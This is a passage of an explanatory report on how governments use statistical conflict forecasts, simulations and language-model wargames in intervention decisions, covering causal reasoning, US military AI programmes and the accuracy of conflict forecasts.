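# Automated Forecasting and Simulation in Foreign Policy and Military Advice

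## Forecasts, simulations and recommendations: the basic terms

Automated forecasting and simulation in foreign policy uses computer models to estimate how likely a crisis is, simulate how it might unfold and propose what a government should do about it. Some models are statistical and produce tables of expected deaths by country. Some run through an invented conflict hundreds of times. Others are language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to answer written questions and, on request, to play a role such as head of government. An adviser may show a minister output from any of these models, sometimes from several on one page, and the claims in these outputs differ a good deal in strength.

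This report covers decisions about whether and how to intervene. An intervention is a deliberate diplomatic, economic or military act, such as sanctions, mediation or a naval deployment, by which a government tries to change the course of events in another country or between countries. Most of the public argument about military AI concerns a different subject, the choice of individual targets once fighting has begun, and focuses on autonomous weapons and software of the kind Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of whether to use force at all. The UN Charter's ban on force and its exceptions apply to that decision, while international humanitarian law governs how the parties fight. Erskine and Miller expect AI to enter the decision in two ways. One is automated self-defence, where a machine in effect starts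 the war. The other is decision support, such as advice to a minister, where a system supplies predictions or recommendations and people still decide.

### Three families of tool

Statistical early-warning models find patterns in past violence and project them forward. The best-known example may be the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It predicts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page. Its inputs include earlier violence, economic and climate data, geography and political institutions. For 2026 it projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan (PRIO, 2025). ACLED, which records political violence around the world, forecasts events instead of deaths. Its system predicts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for each of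 the next six four-week periods, down to province level (ACLED, *CAST methodology*). PRIO's list of inputs to VIEWS does not include the options open to a minister. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, calls its forecasts best estimates and adds that diplomacy or outside intervention can change the course of a conflict.

Combat and crisis simulations start from assumptions about how things work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses "model" to mean a representation of a system or process, and "simulation" to mean running such models through time. A combat simulation might include numbers of ships, missile ranges and hit rates. A crisis simulation also needs rules for how governments and commanders respond to one another. The analyst sets the starting position, the computer draws random numbers for events that depend on chance, and repeated runs give a spread of outcomes.

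A wargame adds players, human or machine, who make decisions in an invented conflict and then face the results. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements: the players' decisions, friction introduced by the game's mechanics, and feedback. Someone or something must also decide the results of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. An umpire can rely on professional judgement, apply fixed rules and data, or apply the rules but overrule them when the result looks wrong. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit played such games from 1942 to 1945 to work out how U-boats were attacking convoys. Players acting as escort commanders watched through a screen that restricted their view to what they would have known in a real battle, with the U-boats' tracks hidden. The games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships, where the escorts had not been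 looking for them, and this proved correct.

Language models can take over several of these jobs. A user can ask one for the probability of a war, have it play the leaders on both sides, or have it draft a list of options. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system in which a language model plays each leader and also adjudicates. The leaders state their plans in ordinary prose, and the adjudicator is told to combine the plans into one account of what happens next. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction made it include riots and other events that no leader had ordered. Programs had replaced human players before, for instance at the RAND Corporation in the 1980s, but mostly in games with a fixed menu of moves. Hogan and Brennen point out that a game without human players is, strictly, a simulated wargame.

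Companies already sell language models for this kind of work. Scale AI, for example, has promoted a version of Meta's Llama for planning military operations. Erskine and Miller argue that language models predict which symbol is likely to come next and do not seek the truth, so even a correct answer is something the model made up that happens to match reality. This may be a fair account of the mechanism, but it does not establish how often the answers match reality, which has to be measured.

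### The escort case

Suppose an ally in a dispute with a neighbour over a strait asks a government to send warships to escort merchant vessels through it. The minister wants to know whether escorts would calm the dispute or cause escalation, a move to a more coercive or violent level of conflict. In March 2026, for example, Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, refused an American request for ships in the Strait of Hormuz because sending them could escalate tensions, as Goreja reported in *Trump seeks allies' help in Strait of Hormuz*.

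The minister's staff consult a tool that combines all three families. The case and its figures are invented. "War" here means fighting between the ally and its neighbour that kills at least 100 people within six months.

| Output | Question | Result in the escort case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How likely is the event? | War: 30 per cent |
| Conditional forecast | How likely is the event in cases where something else is observed? | War: 20 per cent where the government sends escorts, 35 per cent where it does not |
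| Simulated outcome | What happens in the model when the analyst puts the escorts in or leaves them out? | War in 220 of 1,000 runs with escorts and 340 of 1,000 without |
| Recommendation | What should the government do? | Send the escorts |

### From the forecast to the conditional forecast

A forecast makes a more limited claim than a simulation or a recommendation. It gives the probability of an event, whatever the causes and whatever the government does. It can be checked only if it has a date and a definition of the event. For this reason, *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for American intelligence analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls for the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. It also sets a vocabulary for probabilities, in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. The same forecast can therefore reach a minister as "war is unlikely"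 or "there is a 30 per cent chance of war", though ministers may react differently to the two wordings.

A single outcome, whether war or peace, cannot show whether a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of war within six months was right. Checking the tool's probabilities requires many forecasts. Of all the events to which it gave a 30 per cent chance, about three in ten should have happened. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, and a handful of forecasts provides little evidence of it.

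The conditional forecast is the first step up. It adds a claim about which things go together: war is less common in the cases with escorts. The figures in the table have to fit one another, and they do if the tool puts the chance that the government sends escorts at one in three:

1/3 × 20 per cent + 2/3 × 35 per cent = 30 per cent.

The headline forecast of 30 per cent therefore already includes a guess about the minister's own decision. It is a mistake to read it as the risk of war if the government stays out, because the tool's estimate for that case is 35 per cent.

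Checking a conditional forecast takes more data than checking a plain one. If the government sends the ships, nobody can ever score the 35 per cent forecast, and the 20 per cent forecast has to be assessed together with forecasts for other crises in which a government sent escorts, of which there may not be many.

### From observed cases to the effect of escorts

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it in the same crisis. The conditional forecast compares different crises, and governments do not choose at random which ones to send ships into. Subtracting 20 from 35 and telling the minister that escorts lower the risk of war by 15 points would therefore be a much stronger claim than the forecast itself.

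The Strait of Hormuz shows that the comparison can mislead badly in both directions. France and Britain planned an escort and mine-clearing mission to begin once the fighting with Iran had died down, according to ABC News' *What to know about the demining and escort mission* (2026). Hilotin's *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* likewise described the mission as depending on an end to hostilities. If it sails, the record will show European escorts coinciding with little fighting, because that was the condition for sailing. American forces, meanwhile, protected ships under fire, and monitors counted 17 tankers struck in the strait in November 2026, as IBTimes Australia reported in *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. A model trained on the American record alone might well associate escorts with attacks, but neither record isolates the effect of an escort.

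There is a standard notation for the distinction, and Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, apply it to forecasting. P(Y) is the forecast of an event Y. P(Y | X) is the conditional forecast, where X is something that the forecaster observes. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody reaches in and sets X. For the strait, the effect of the escorts is

P(war | do(escorts)) − P(war | do(no escorts)).

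Lee and colleagues can score do(X) forecasts because they test them in a computer strategy game, Freeciv. They copy a saved game, change one thing in the copy, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and play on to see what happens. Events in the real strait can't be replayed in this way. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), another set of tests for forecasting models, uses data from known processes because real data seldom include the outcome under a newly chosen setting.

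Forecasting software can blur the distinction even when the data are sufficient for a correct answer. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) examined general-purpose forecasting models that accept a planned future path for a control variable, so users may ask "what if we set it differently?" The paper tested them on pairs of artificial systems. Where the data were sufficient to reveal the true effects, ordinary least-squares regression recovered all of the difference between the paired systems, while Chronos-2 recovered 75 per cent and TiRex-2 34 per cent. A minister's question "what if we send the ships?" has the same form, although these were not conflict models.

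### From the simulated strait to the real one

The simulation appears to solve the problem because the analyst adds or removes the escorts and changes nothing else, just as Lee and colleagues alter a saved game. Within the model, the escorts therefore cause the 12-percentage-point difference between 340 and 220 wars in 1,000 runs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2 points with 1,000 independent runs on each side. With 10,000 runs on each side, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

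Running a simulation more times does not correct its assumptions. The model needs a rule for what the neighbour's captains do when they find a warship beside the tanker they meant to stop. If the rule has them turn away, escorts will prevent wars in the simulation, but if it has them open fire one time in ten, escorts may well start some. Hogan and Brennen's results suggest how much such a choice can matter. They ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each pairing of leaders, changing only the short description of each leader's goals. When both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs. It broke out in 4 when one of them was instead prepared to start a war, and in 14 when both were. Hogan and Brennen cautioned against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly holds that wargames with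 human players can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable.

Validation is testing whether a model represents the world well enough for its intended use. The evidence has to bear on the model's assumptions, because the model produces both war and peace across its runs, and a real war would therefore be weak evidence against it. Better evidence would be encounters at sea in which the neighbour's captains did not follow the model's rule for their behaviour, or a past crisis that the model cannot reproduce from the facts of the time. An adviser who skips validation and tells the minister that "escorts cut the risk of war by 12 points" has left out the words "in the model". The omission turns a result about the model into a claim about the world, which is probably the least supported step in the escort case and is easy to miss in the wording.

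### From an effect to a recommendation

Suppose, generously, that the 12 points are right. "Send the escorts" still does not follow. Escorts cost money, sailors may die, and the government may find itself in a war that it could have watched from outside. On a simple reckoning, sending the ships is worthwhile only if

0.12 × (harm of a war) > (cost and risk of the escorts),

which is to say, if the war would be more than about eight times as bad as the escorts are costly. If the true reduction is 3 points, the war has to be more than 33 times as bad. The simulation supplies neither side's harm and cost. Somebody has to decide how much an ally's losses count against one's own, and the tool's developer may have settled that in advance without the minister's knowledge.

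A recommendation also ranks the options, so it depends on which ones the tool considered. Here the tool compared escorts only with doing nothing. In March 2026 Britain was considering aerial minesweepers instead of warships, according to Goreja. If a tool never simulated minesweepers or mediation, its results cannot show that escorts are better than either.

The outcome in the strait is weak evidence about the recommendation, because both reckless and sensible deployments can end well or badly. The recommendation fails if the effect in the model does not occur in reality, if the minister would not accept the weights, or if an unexamined option would have done better. The tool in the escort case both estimates the risk and picks the policy, whereas American intelligence agencies leave recommendations to others. Their community "does not make policy recommendations", according to ODNI's *Objectivity*,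 a public statement of their role, and the *Analytic Standards* forbid analysts to let a preference for a policy influence their judgements.

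## Which governments use these tools, and for what

The tool in the escort case is invented, but most of its parts exist, and American forces use several of them. Most of the public record is about the United States, partly because it publishes so much. In WBHM's public-radio report *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab calls that openness a significant advantage for American adversaries. A short list of known Chinese or Iranian projects is therefore poor evidence that either country has few.

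The known uses of these tools vary in how closely they relate to a decision about whether to intervene. Training and research are the furthest from such a decision. Force planning, which covers what to buy and how many people to employ, and campaign planning, which covers how to fight a particular war if it happens, fall in between. Advice during a crisis is the closest, but there is the least evidence that governments use the tools for it.

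Much of the current American work falls under a strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, issued on 9 January 2026. In it the secretary of war ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each of which had to hold a first demonstration with its intended users by 9 July. Three concern simulation or advice. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up the development of simulations that use AI. Agent Network covers "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Project Grant is supposed to change how the United States deters its adversaries. The secretary also told the Pentagon's director of cost assessment to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. This gives commanders who plan wargames a budgetary reason to include AI even if it doesn't improve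 the game.

### Training and research

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that does work for the Pentagon, built the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE) to stand in for human players in wargames. In its simplest form, SAGE simulates a meeting of the National Security Council, where the president's senior officials argue over what to do, and chatbots play some or all of the officials. Chatbots can also play the staff who brief a human participant, the agencies that carry out the orders, foreign governments, enemy leaders and the adjudicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*.

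SAGE's immediate use is to let one official practice handling a crisis on demand, without assembling a team. Former senior Pentagon officials were among the early testers. SAGE can also run with no humans, which allows hundreds of games in a few days. James Miller, a former under secretary of defense who now works at the laboratory, told a wargaming conference that in this mode it "loves to go off the rails". His colleague Andrew Mara said the goal was to notice strange outcomes and recurring patterns that people should then think through, not to find "the answer". That seems a sensible limit, but a recurring pattern may come from the tendencies of the language model that plays every part.

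SAGE may come to be used for advice as well as training. Parts of the Defense and Energy departments and of the intelligence community have asked APL for versions of its wargaming tools that run on classified networks with secret data about adversaries. Miller recommends wargaming for long-term budgets and for working out the next move during a crisis. SAGE would need little change for use in a crisis, since an official could simulate a council meeting about a real situation instead of an imaginary one. Breaking Defense does not report that anyone has used it this way.

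Ender's Foundry also seems to be for training and research. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, described it to a congressional subcommittee in May as an advanced simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). It draws on data from live exercises, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, is a partner. Nothing in this description suggests that it advises on whether to go to war.

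Results from Ender's Foundry and Project Grant are hard to find. Stanley's office was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 18 November 2026, when the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026). Under its old name, the office described each project on its website with the same single sentence as the January memorandum. The office's *Organization* lists the launches of Agent Network and a drone project, Swarm Forge, among its 2026 milestones, but nothing for Ender's Foundry or Project Grant. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, a trade summary from August, also gives only the two projects' aims. There is no public record of whether either project met the July deadline. They may have met it without a public announcement, since Stanley offered to brief the subcommittee's members on each project in more detail.

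Military services and schools are also experimenting with these tools. In October, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed a Marine Corps tournament that pitted humans against AI, the use of AI in wargames that evaluate officers, and the US Naval War College's first conference on the subject.

### Force planning

The best-documented tool for force planning is the US Air Force's WarMatrix, which connects existing combat models and data and uses AI to speed up analysis. The Air Force first used it in the GE 26 Benchmark Wargame, a two-week event in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 participants played more than six moves, each representing 24 hours of the fictional war, and adjudication drew on physics-based models and simulation. According to *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026),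 WarMatrix recorded the main decisions and the evidence behind them so that analysts could trace outcomes back to them.

That record is probably the most useful feature for anyone judging a result later, because it lets them look for the assumption that produced it. The Air Force said the event provided key insights into future capabilities and force design, though none appear in Jamison's account. The event was clearly meant to compare forces and concepts for future wars, not to help decide whether to enter one.

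At the end of 2025, the Air Force asked industry for technology that could run simulations 10,000 times faster than real time, Stassis reported for Military Times. At that rate, a 24-hour move would take under nine seconds. The figure is a requested speed, not a measurement of WarMatrix. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that it planned to apply AI tools to both the American "blue" side and the enemy "red" side of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also reports Niewood's more tentative idea that simulated commanders and operators might help represent the fog of war. Niewood conceded that the Air Force does not really know how to include that fog even for its own side. It has even less information for simulating the commanders of an enemy such as China, which has fought no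 recent major regional war that Americans could observe.

APL's second tool, GenWar, is meant to make it easier to use AFSIM, a combat simulation that the American military uses widely. A team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up one AFSIM scenario. Kelly Diaz, who heads advanced concepts at APL, took a week of AFSIM training and says she still can't do anything in it. With GenWar, a commander or policymaker types a request in ordinary English. A language model turns the request into inputs for AFSIM, which rejects any that make no sense and then runs the simulation as it always has. Breaking Defense reports that the translation takes minutes. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* reports a demonstrated time of under two weeks for a complete new military scenario.

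Mara says this arrangement makes the AI obey the laws of physics, so it cannot land 16 aircraft on the moon. That deals with physical errors, but a mistaken assumption about how people behave, such as the captains in the escort case, would still pass through GenWar's filter, and the policymaker who typed the request may never see it. The month of specialist work was slow, but it at least required somebody to enter the enemy's tactics by hand.

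The US Army applies the same approach to budgets. Under a programme called ARIA, it is building tools that let senior leaders ask "what if" questions, such as how a change in the number of soldiers would affect the munitions it can afford. Staff now do this analysis by hand, which can take weeks, according to Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). Budget questions are much easier than the escort question, because much of the answer is arithmetic on the Army's own accounts and no adversary reacts to it. Fortune's *Pentagon* page lists an $80 million deal in August 2026 for the company Code Metal to modernise military wargaming.

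### Campaign planning

In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype that helps commanders plan military campaigns, test battle scenarios and anticipate threats. According to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025), its first users were to be the commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and it combines language models, simulations and wargames in which software agents play. These agents are programs that carry out a task for a user in several steps without new instructions at each step.

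Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said that it would use modelling and simulation and assess courses of action, the military term for the alternative plans put before a commander, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The public figure on results comes from the seller, Scale AI, whose *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, credits its AI agents with cutting planning time by 36 per cent. That figure does not measure the quality of the plans, since a staff could save the time and produce worse ones, or use it to examine an option that it would otherwise have missed.

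Agent Network is closer to live operations. The Department of War launched it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the deadline for the pace-setting projects. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The release also states that the system does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

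MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials have also said Agent Network's agents will recommend courses of action. A commander who has only a few seconds to choose among those recommendations is poorly placed to ask about other options.

The launch included no test results. The AI office credits the project with "tangible results", but the entry describes a plan that starts with a framework for agents and a first set of targeting agents within a year. The department promises rigorous testing. A Pentagon intelligence-security official from outside the programme was less confident about agents in general, and said that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge. According to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), governing all of them will be nearly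 impossible. The worry is plausible given that Stanley told Congress in May that one Pentagon platform had deployed over 60,000 agents, though most of them presumably do office work.

Project Grant is the hardest of the three projects to classify. The strategy describes its aim as moving deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". According to Stanley's testimony, Indo-Pacific Command co-leads the project, which also helps remove barriers between military and intelligence data, which are governed by separate parts of American law. The stated aim may mean that the department wants to vary the pressure on an adversary, for instance by moving ships, and measure the response. If so, Project Grant is an attempt to estimate the effect of an intervention. The official descriptions are too short to confirm this. They do not explain what counts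 as a result or how anyone would distinguish an adversary's response to the pressure from what it would have done anyway.

### Advice during a crisis

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude during the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the report and notes that, hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic.

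Claude's part may have been smaller than those words suggest. Central Command works through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate large language models, and Palantir was supplying other AI models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Defense One concludes that Claude does not directly recommend targets, but helps coordinate Maven's other components and gives the human operator a simpler way to use them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also places Claude inside Maven.

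This correction deals with targets and doesn't explain the battle scenarios. "Simulating" could mean that an officer asked Claude to describe how Iran might retaliate, which would produce a plausible story. It could also mean that Claude prepared inputs for a combat simulation, much as the language model in GenWar does, or that it summarised the output of one. These three uses would deserve quite different amounts of trust. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the simulations came before the decision to attack. The command may already have had its orders and been working out how to carry them out. Defense One mentions reports that Pentagon leaders used Anthropic's tools to plan the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that planning may also have come after the decision to act.

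In testimony to Congress, Stanley confirmed Maven's role in the war but did not mention Claude. He said Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Maven had more than 50,000 users, and Stanley described it as a single shared view for decision-makers from operators in the field up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. He did not say which Maven output the president was meant to see, and a map of targets is not a forecast of what bombing them would achieve. Joshi similarly says in Defense One's article that Maven brings operational excellence but no causal mechanism that connects the targets to the aims of the war.

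The official account focuses on speed. Stanley's statement describes targeting timelines falling "from days into seconds" in one place and the time to synchronise targeting falling from weeks to hours in another, though these may well be different stages of the work. Defense One contrasts these claims with the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people. The building had belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that targeting had become faster than people could check it. The outdated record alone does not prove that, since a slower process could have missed the change too, but faster planning leaves less time to compare the database with a recent photograph.

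Central Command's set-up has probably changed since. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to move its classified work to other models. If the move went to plan, another company's model now does whatever Claude did there, and evidence about Claude's behaviour in a crisis may not apply to it. Stanley said in September that Maven was expanding into modelling and simulation and into the disposition of forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

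### Diplomacy and other governments

Diplomats have used language models mainly for routine jobs such as speech-writing. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is trying to go further, with money from the Pentagon's AI office. According to WBHM, the lab has experimented with models including ChatGPT and DeepSeek on how to draft peace agreements, prevent nuclear war and monitor ceasefires. One product, Strategic Headwinds, is an interactive program for negotiations to end the war in Ukraine. The lab trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles setting out each side's position, and uses it to look for areas of agreement that might lead to a ceasefire.

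Peace treaties are a biased sample because failed talks don't produce them. A model trained mainly on treaties may produce text that resembles an agreement but predict poorly which proposals would make a delegation walk out. WBHM's report names no negotiator who has used the program. Benjamin Jensen, the lab's director, says that AI for foreign-policy decisions is still in its infancy. He cites a system that, when asked about deterrence in the Arctic, treated deterrence as policing and raised the possibility of arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. He proposes more training on treaties and diplomatic cables.

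Information about other governments is incomplete. The US State Department is experimenting with its own systems, and Britain is working on "novel technologies" for diplomacy, including AI for planning negotiation scenarios. Researchers in Iran are also studying the subject. The Dutch foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service reportedly use statistical early-warning models of the same type as VIEWS, and a project in Munich reportedly makes predictions for Germany's defence ministry. These models can draw officials' attention to a country before a crisis, but it is unclear how often a warning has changed what a minister did.

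European armed forces are also trying AI in wargames. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*, Wargaming Weekly's summer 2026 reading list, includes an evaluation of an AI-powered adversary in a NATO wargame about an Arctic crisis and an article on French and NATO games that prepare for a clash with Russia. The German armed forces' university in Hamburg has agreed to work with Capital Shield on strategic simulations. China appears to have standards for what it calls intelligent wargaming, judging by the title of another article on the list. Standards would suggest that China has, or expects to have, enough of these systems to want them built alike, but they would not show that a Chinese leader has acted on a simulated result.

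### Sharing between allies

US allies already share some of the games and data systems connected to these tools. Allied planners attended the first WarMatrix game, and the Air Force says WarMatrix's design makes it easier to work with coalition partners. Stanley's testimony describes Sky Blue Environment, which the Pentagon's AI office and US European Command built together. The United States, NATO and the EU use Sky Blue to coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine, and the system also hosts the Pentagon's War Data Platform. A related project, Koravai, is a register of weapons, training and logistics for the countries that help Ukraine.

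As Stanley describes them, these systems hold shared facts, such as who is delivering what. There is no public information on whether allies also exchange forecasts, simulated outcomes or recommendations. Such exchanges would matter a good deal in the escort case. Suppose the ally's staff had also simulated the strait and found that escorts prevent wars. The minister might take this as a second opinion, but it would add little independent evidence if both governments had bought the same software, or had used different software with the same language model playing the neighbour's captains.

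## How conflict forecasts are made and how accurate they are

The escort tool's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of war could come from a statistical model trained on records of past violence or from a language model that searches the news. Statistical models are fairly good at identifying the countries where many people will die in conflict next year, mostly because many are already dying there, but they are poor at predicting new wars. Language models can take account of a speech or a fleet movement, and by mid-2026 the best were nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters, though mainly on short-term questions with clear answers.

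### From event data to a monthly forecast

A statistical forecast starts with a list of violent events. The Kansas Event Data System was an early attempt to extract such lists from news reports automatically, recording who did what to whom (Muki and Owolabi, *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, 2026). DARPA built on this in 2007 with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which used events from news stories to forecast rebellions, insurgencies and international crises for American commanders, at first in Asia and the Pacific. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) calls the results of two decades of conflict models disappointing.

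VIEWS and CAST rely more on human coders. ACLED pays about 150 researchers to track riots, crackdowns, gang warfare and military attacks, and CAST is trained on their records. VIEWS uses death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Both datasets depend heavily on journalism, so they are likely to miss attacks that no reporter hears about.

Language models could do the coding more cheaply, but small ones make systematic mistakes. Muki and Owolabi had four small models sort 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon into ACLED's six categories. The models classified 62 to 79 per cent correctly, compared with 94 to 97 per cent for two models the researchers had trained on ACLED's African records. One of the four, Gemma, labelled up to 18 per cent of battles as attacks on civilians. The best language models are far larger than these four, so the result mainly shows the risk of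 using small models to save money.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the German armed forces' university in Munich that illustrates the next steps. The model uses VIEWS data, which divide Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. The data have one row for each square in each month since 1990. Each row contains the predictors: recent deaths in the square, its population, natural resources, geography, climate and vegetation, and limited economic data. According to Uppsala University, VIEWS publishes forecasts at this scale for the same two regions, and by country for the whole world.

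To train a model, forecasters pair each row with the deaths that UCDP recorded some months later, and an algorithm searches for patterns. Mittermaier and colleagues trained a separate model for each lead time from 3 to 14 months, because the data arrive about three months late and they wanted to cover a full year. For example, they forecast December 2018 using what was known 14 months earlier, in October 2017. The algorithm could learn only from rows up to August 2016, the last month whose outcome 14 months later was already known. Training on later rows makes a model look much more accurate in tests than it is in use.

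The model first estimates the probability that anyone dies in the square that month, and then how many die if anyone does. Both stages use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether more than five people died there last month. One common method, a random forest, builds hundreds of trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Using two stages helps because deaths are rare at this scale, with about 50 of the 13,110 squares (less than 0.4 per cent) recording any in an average month.

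CAST applies the same logic to counts of events. Its predictors include infant mortality and whether peace talks have taken place, according to The Economist, which gives the example of the Brazilian state of Ceará, where CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings for July 2023. Criminal factions had already been fighting there, however, and when the numbers are this small, a forecast that a month will resemble the previous few will sometimes be exactly right.

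A single precise number can also mislead. On 1 April 2026 the International Organisation for Migration forecast that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. Three weeks later, one of its data scientists thought the figure might be off by only a few per cent. That would be impressive, but the last four digits would still carry no information. Mittermaier and colleagues instead forecast a range of possible death tolls for each square and give the probability of each toll.

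### Why past violence predicts best

The Economist sums up the view of Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, as "the best predictor of conflict is past conflict". This is partly because wars restart. Mittermaier and colleagues add that past violence probably stands in for unmeasured causes, such as a local feud or an armed group's finances. The level of violence also changes from month to month, while most other predictors barely move. Terrain and infant mortality may show that a country is at risk of war, but not in which month the war will start. Current systems are therefore much better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence will break out.

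VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024, according to PRIO's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). These results are hard to judge because copying the previous year's ten deadliest countries would also get many of them right, and PRIO does not report how many. Mittermaier and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind, testing their models on each year from 2018 to 2023 against simple benchmarks built from conflict history. Their models scored better in almost every case. The absolute differences in score were small, but small differences can matter when wars are rare, as the next part explains.

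New wars in previously peaceful countries are much harder to forecast. The strongest predictor, past violence, is zero in every month before the war, and there are few earlier cases to learn from. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh instead sort the text of millions of newspaper articles into topics and use each topic's share of coverage as a predictor. Unlike terrain, coverage changes quickly. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) write in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* that this method gives useful warnings even in countries with no earlier conflict.

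Rauh's project, Conflict Forecast, detected a surge of discussion about military activity in Russian media in April 2023. The Janeway Institute's *Conflict forecast in National News* (2023) suggests that this might have signalled the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny two months later. But Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine, which gave its media many other reasons to discuss the military. The example was also chosen after the mutiny, and it leaves out surges that were not followed by conflict.

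Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, but only where there is already fighting. He considers all the models unreliable for predicting new conflicts. This is one user's judgement, but he is not selling a model, and his view agrees with what the model-builders report.

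### Scoring warnings of rare events

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)².

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. The score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates dangerous cases from safe ones, which a test of calibration alone does not measure.

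Rare events make the score hard to read. Suppose a war starts in 1 per cent of country-months, and a model gives a probability of 1 per cent for every country in every month. Its Brier score is

0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099.

That looks excellent, and the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless as a warning because it gives Switzerland and Sudan the same probability.

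Suppose a model that does raise alarms covers 1,000 country-months, or about 170 countries for half a year, and 10 wars start in that time. It raises an alarm before 80 per cent of the wars and in 5 per cent of the country-months in which no war starts.

| | War starts | No war starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |
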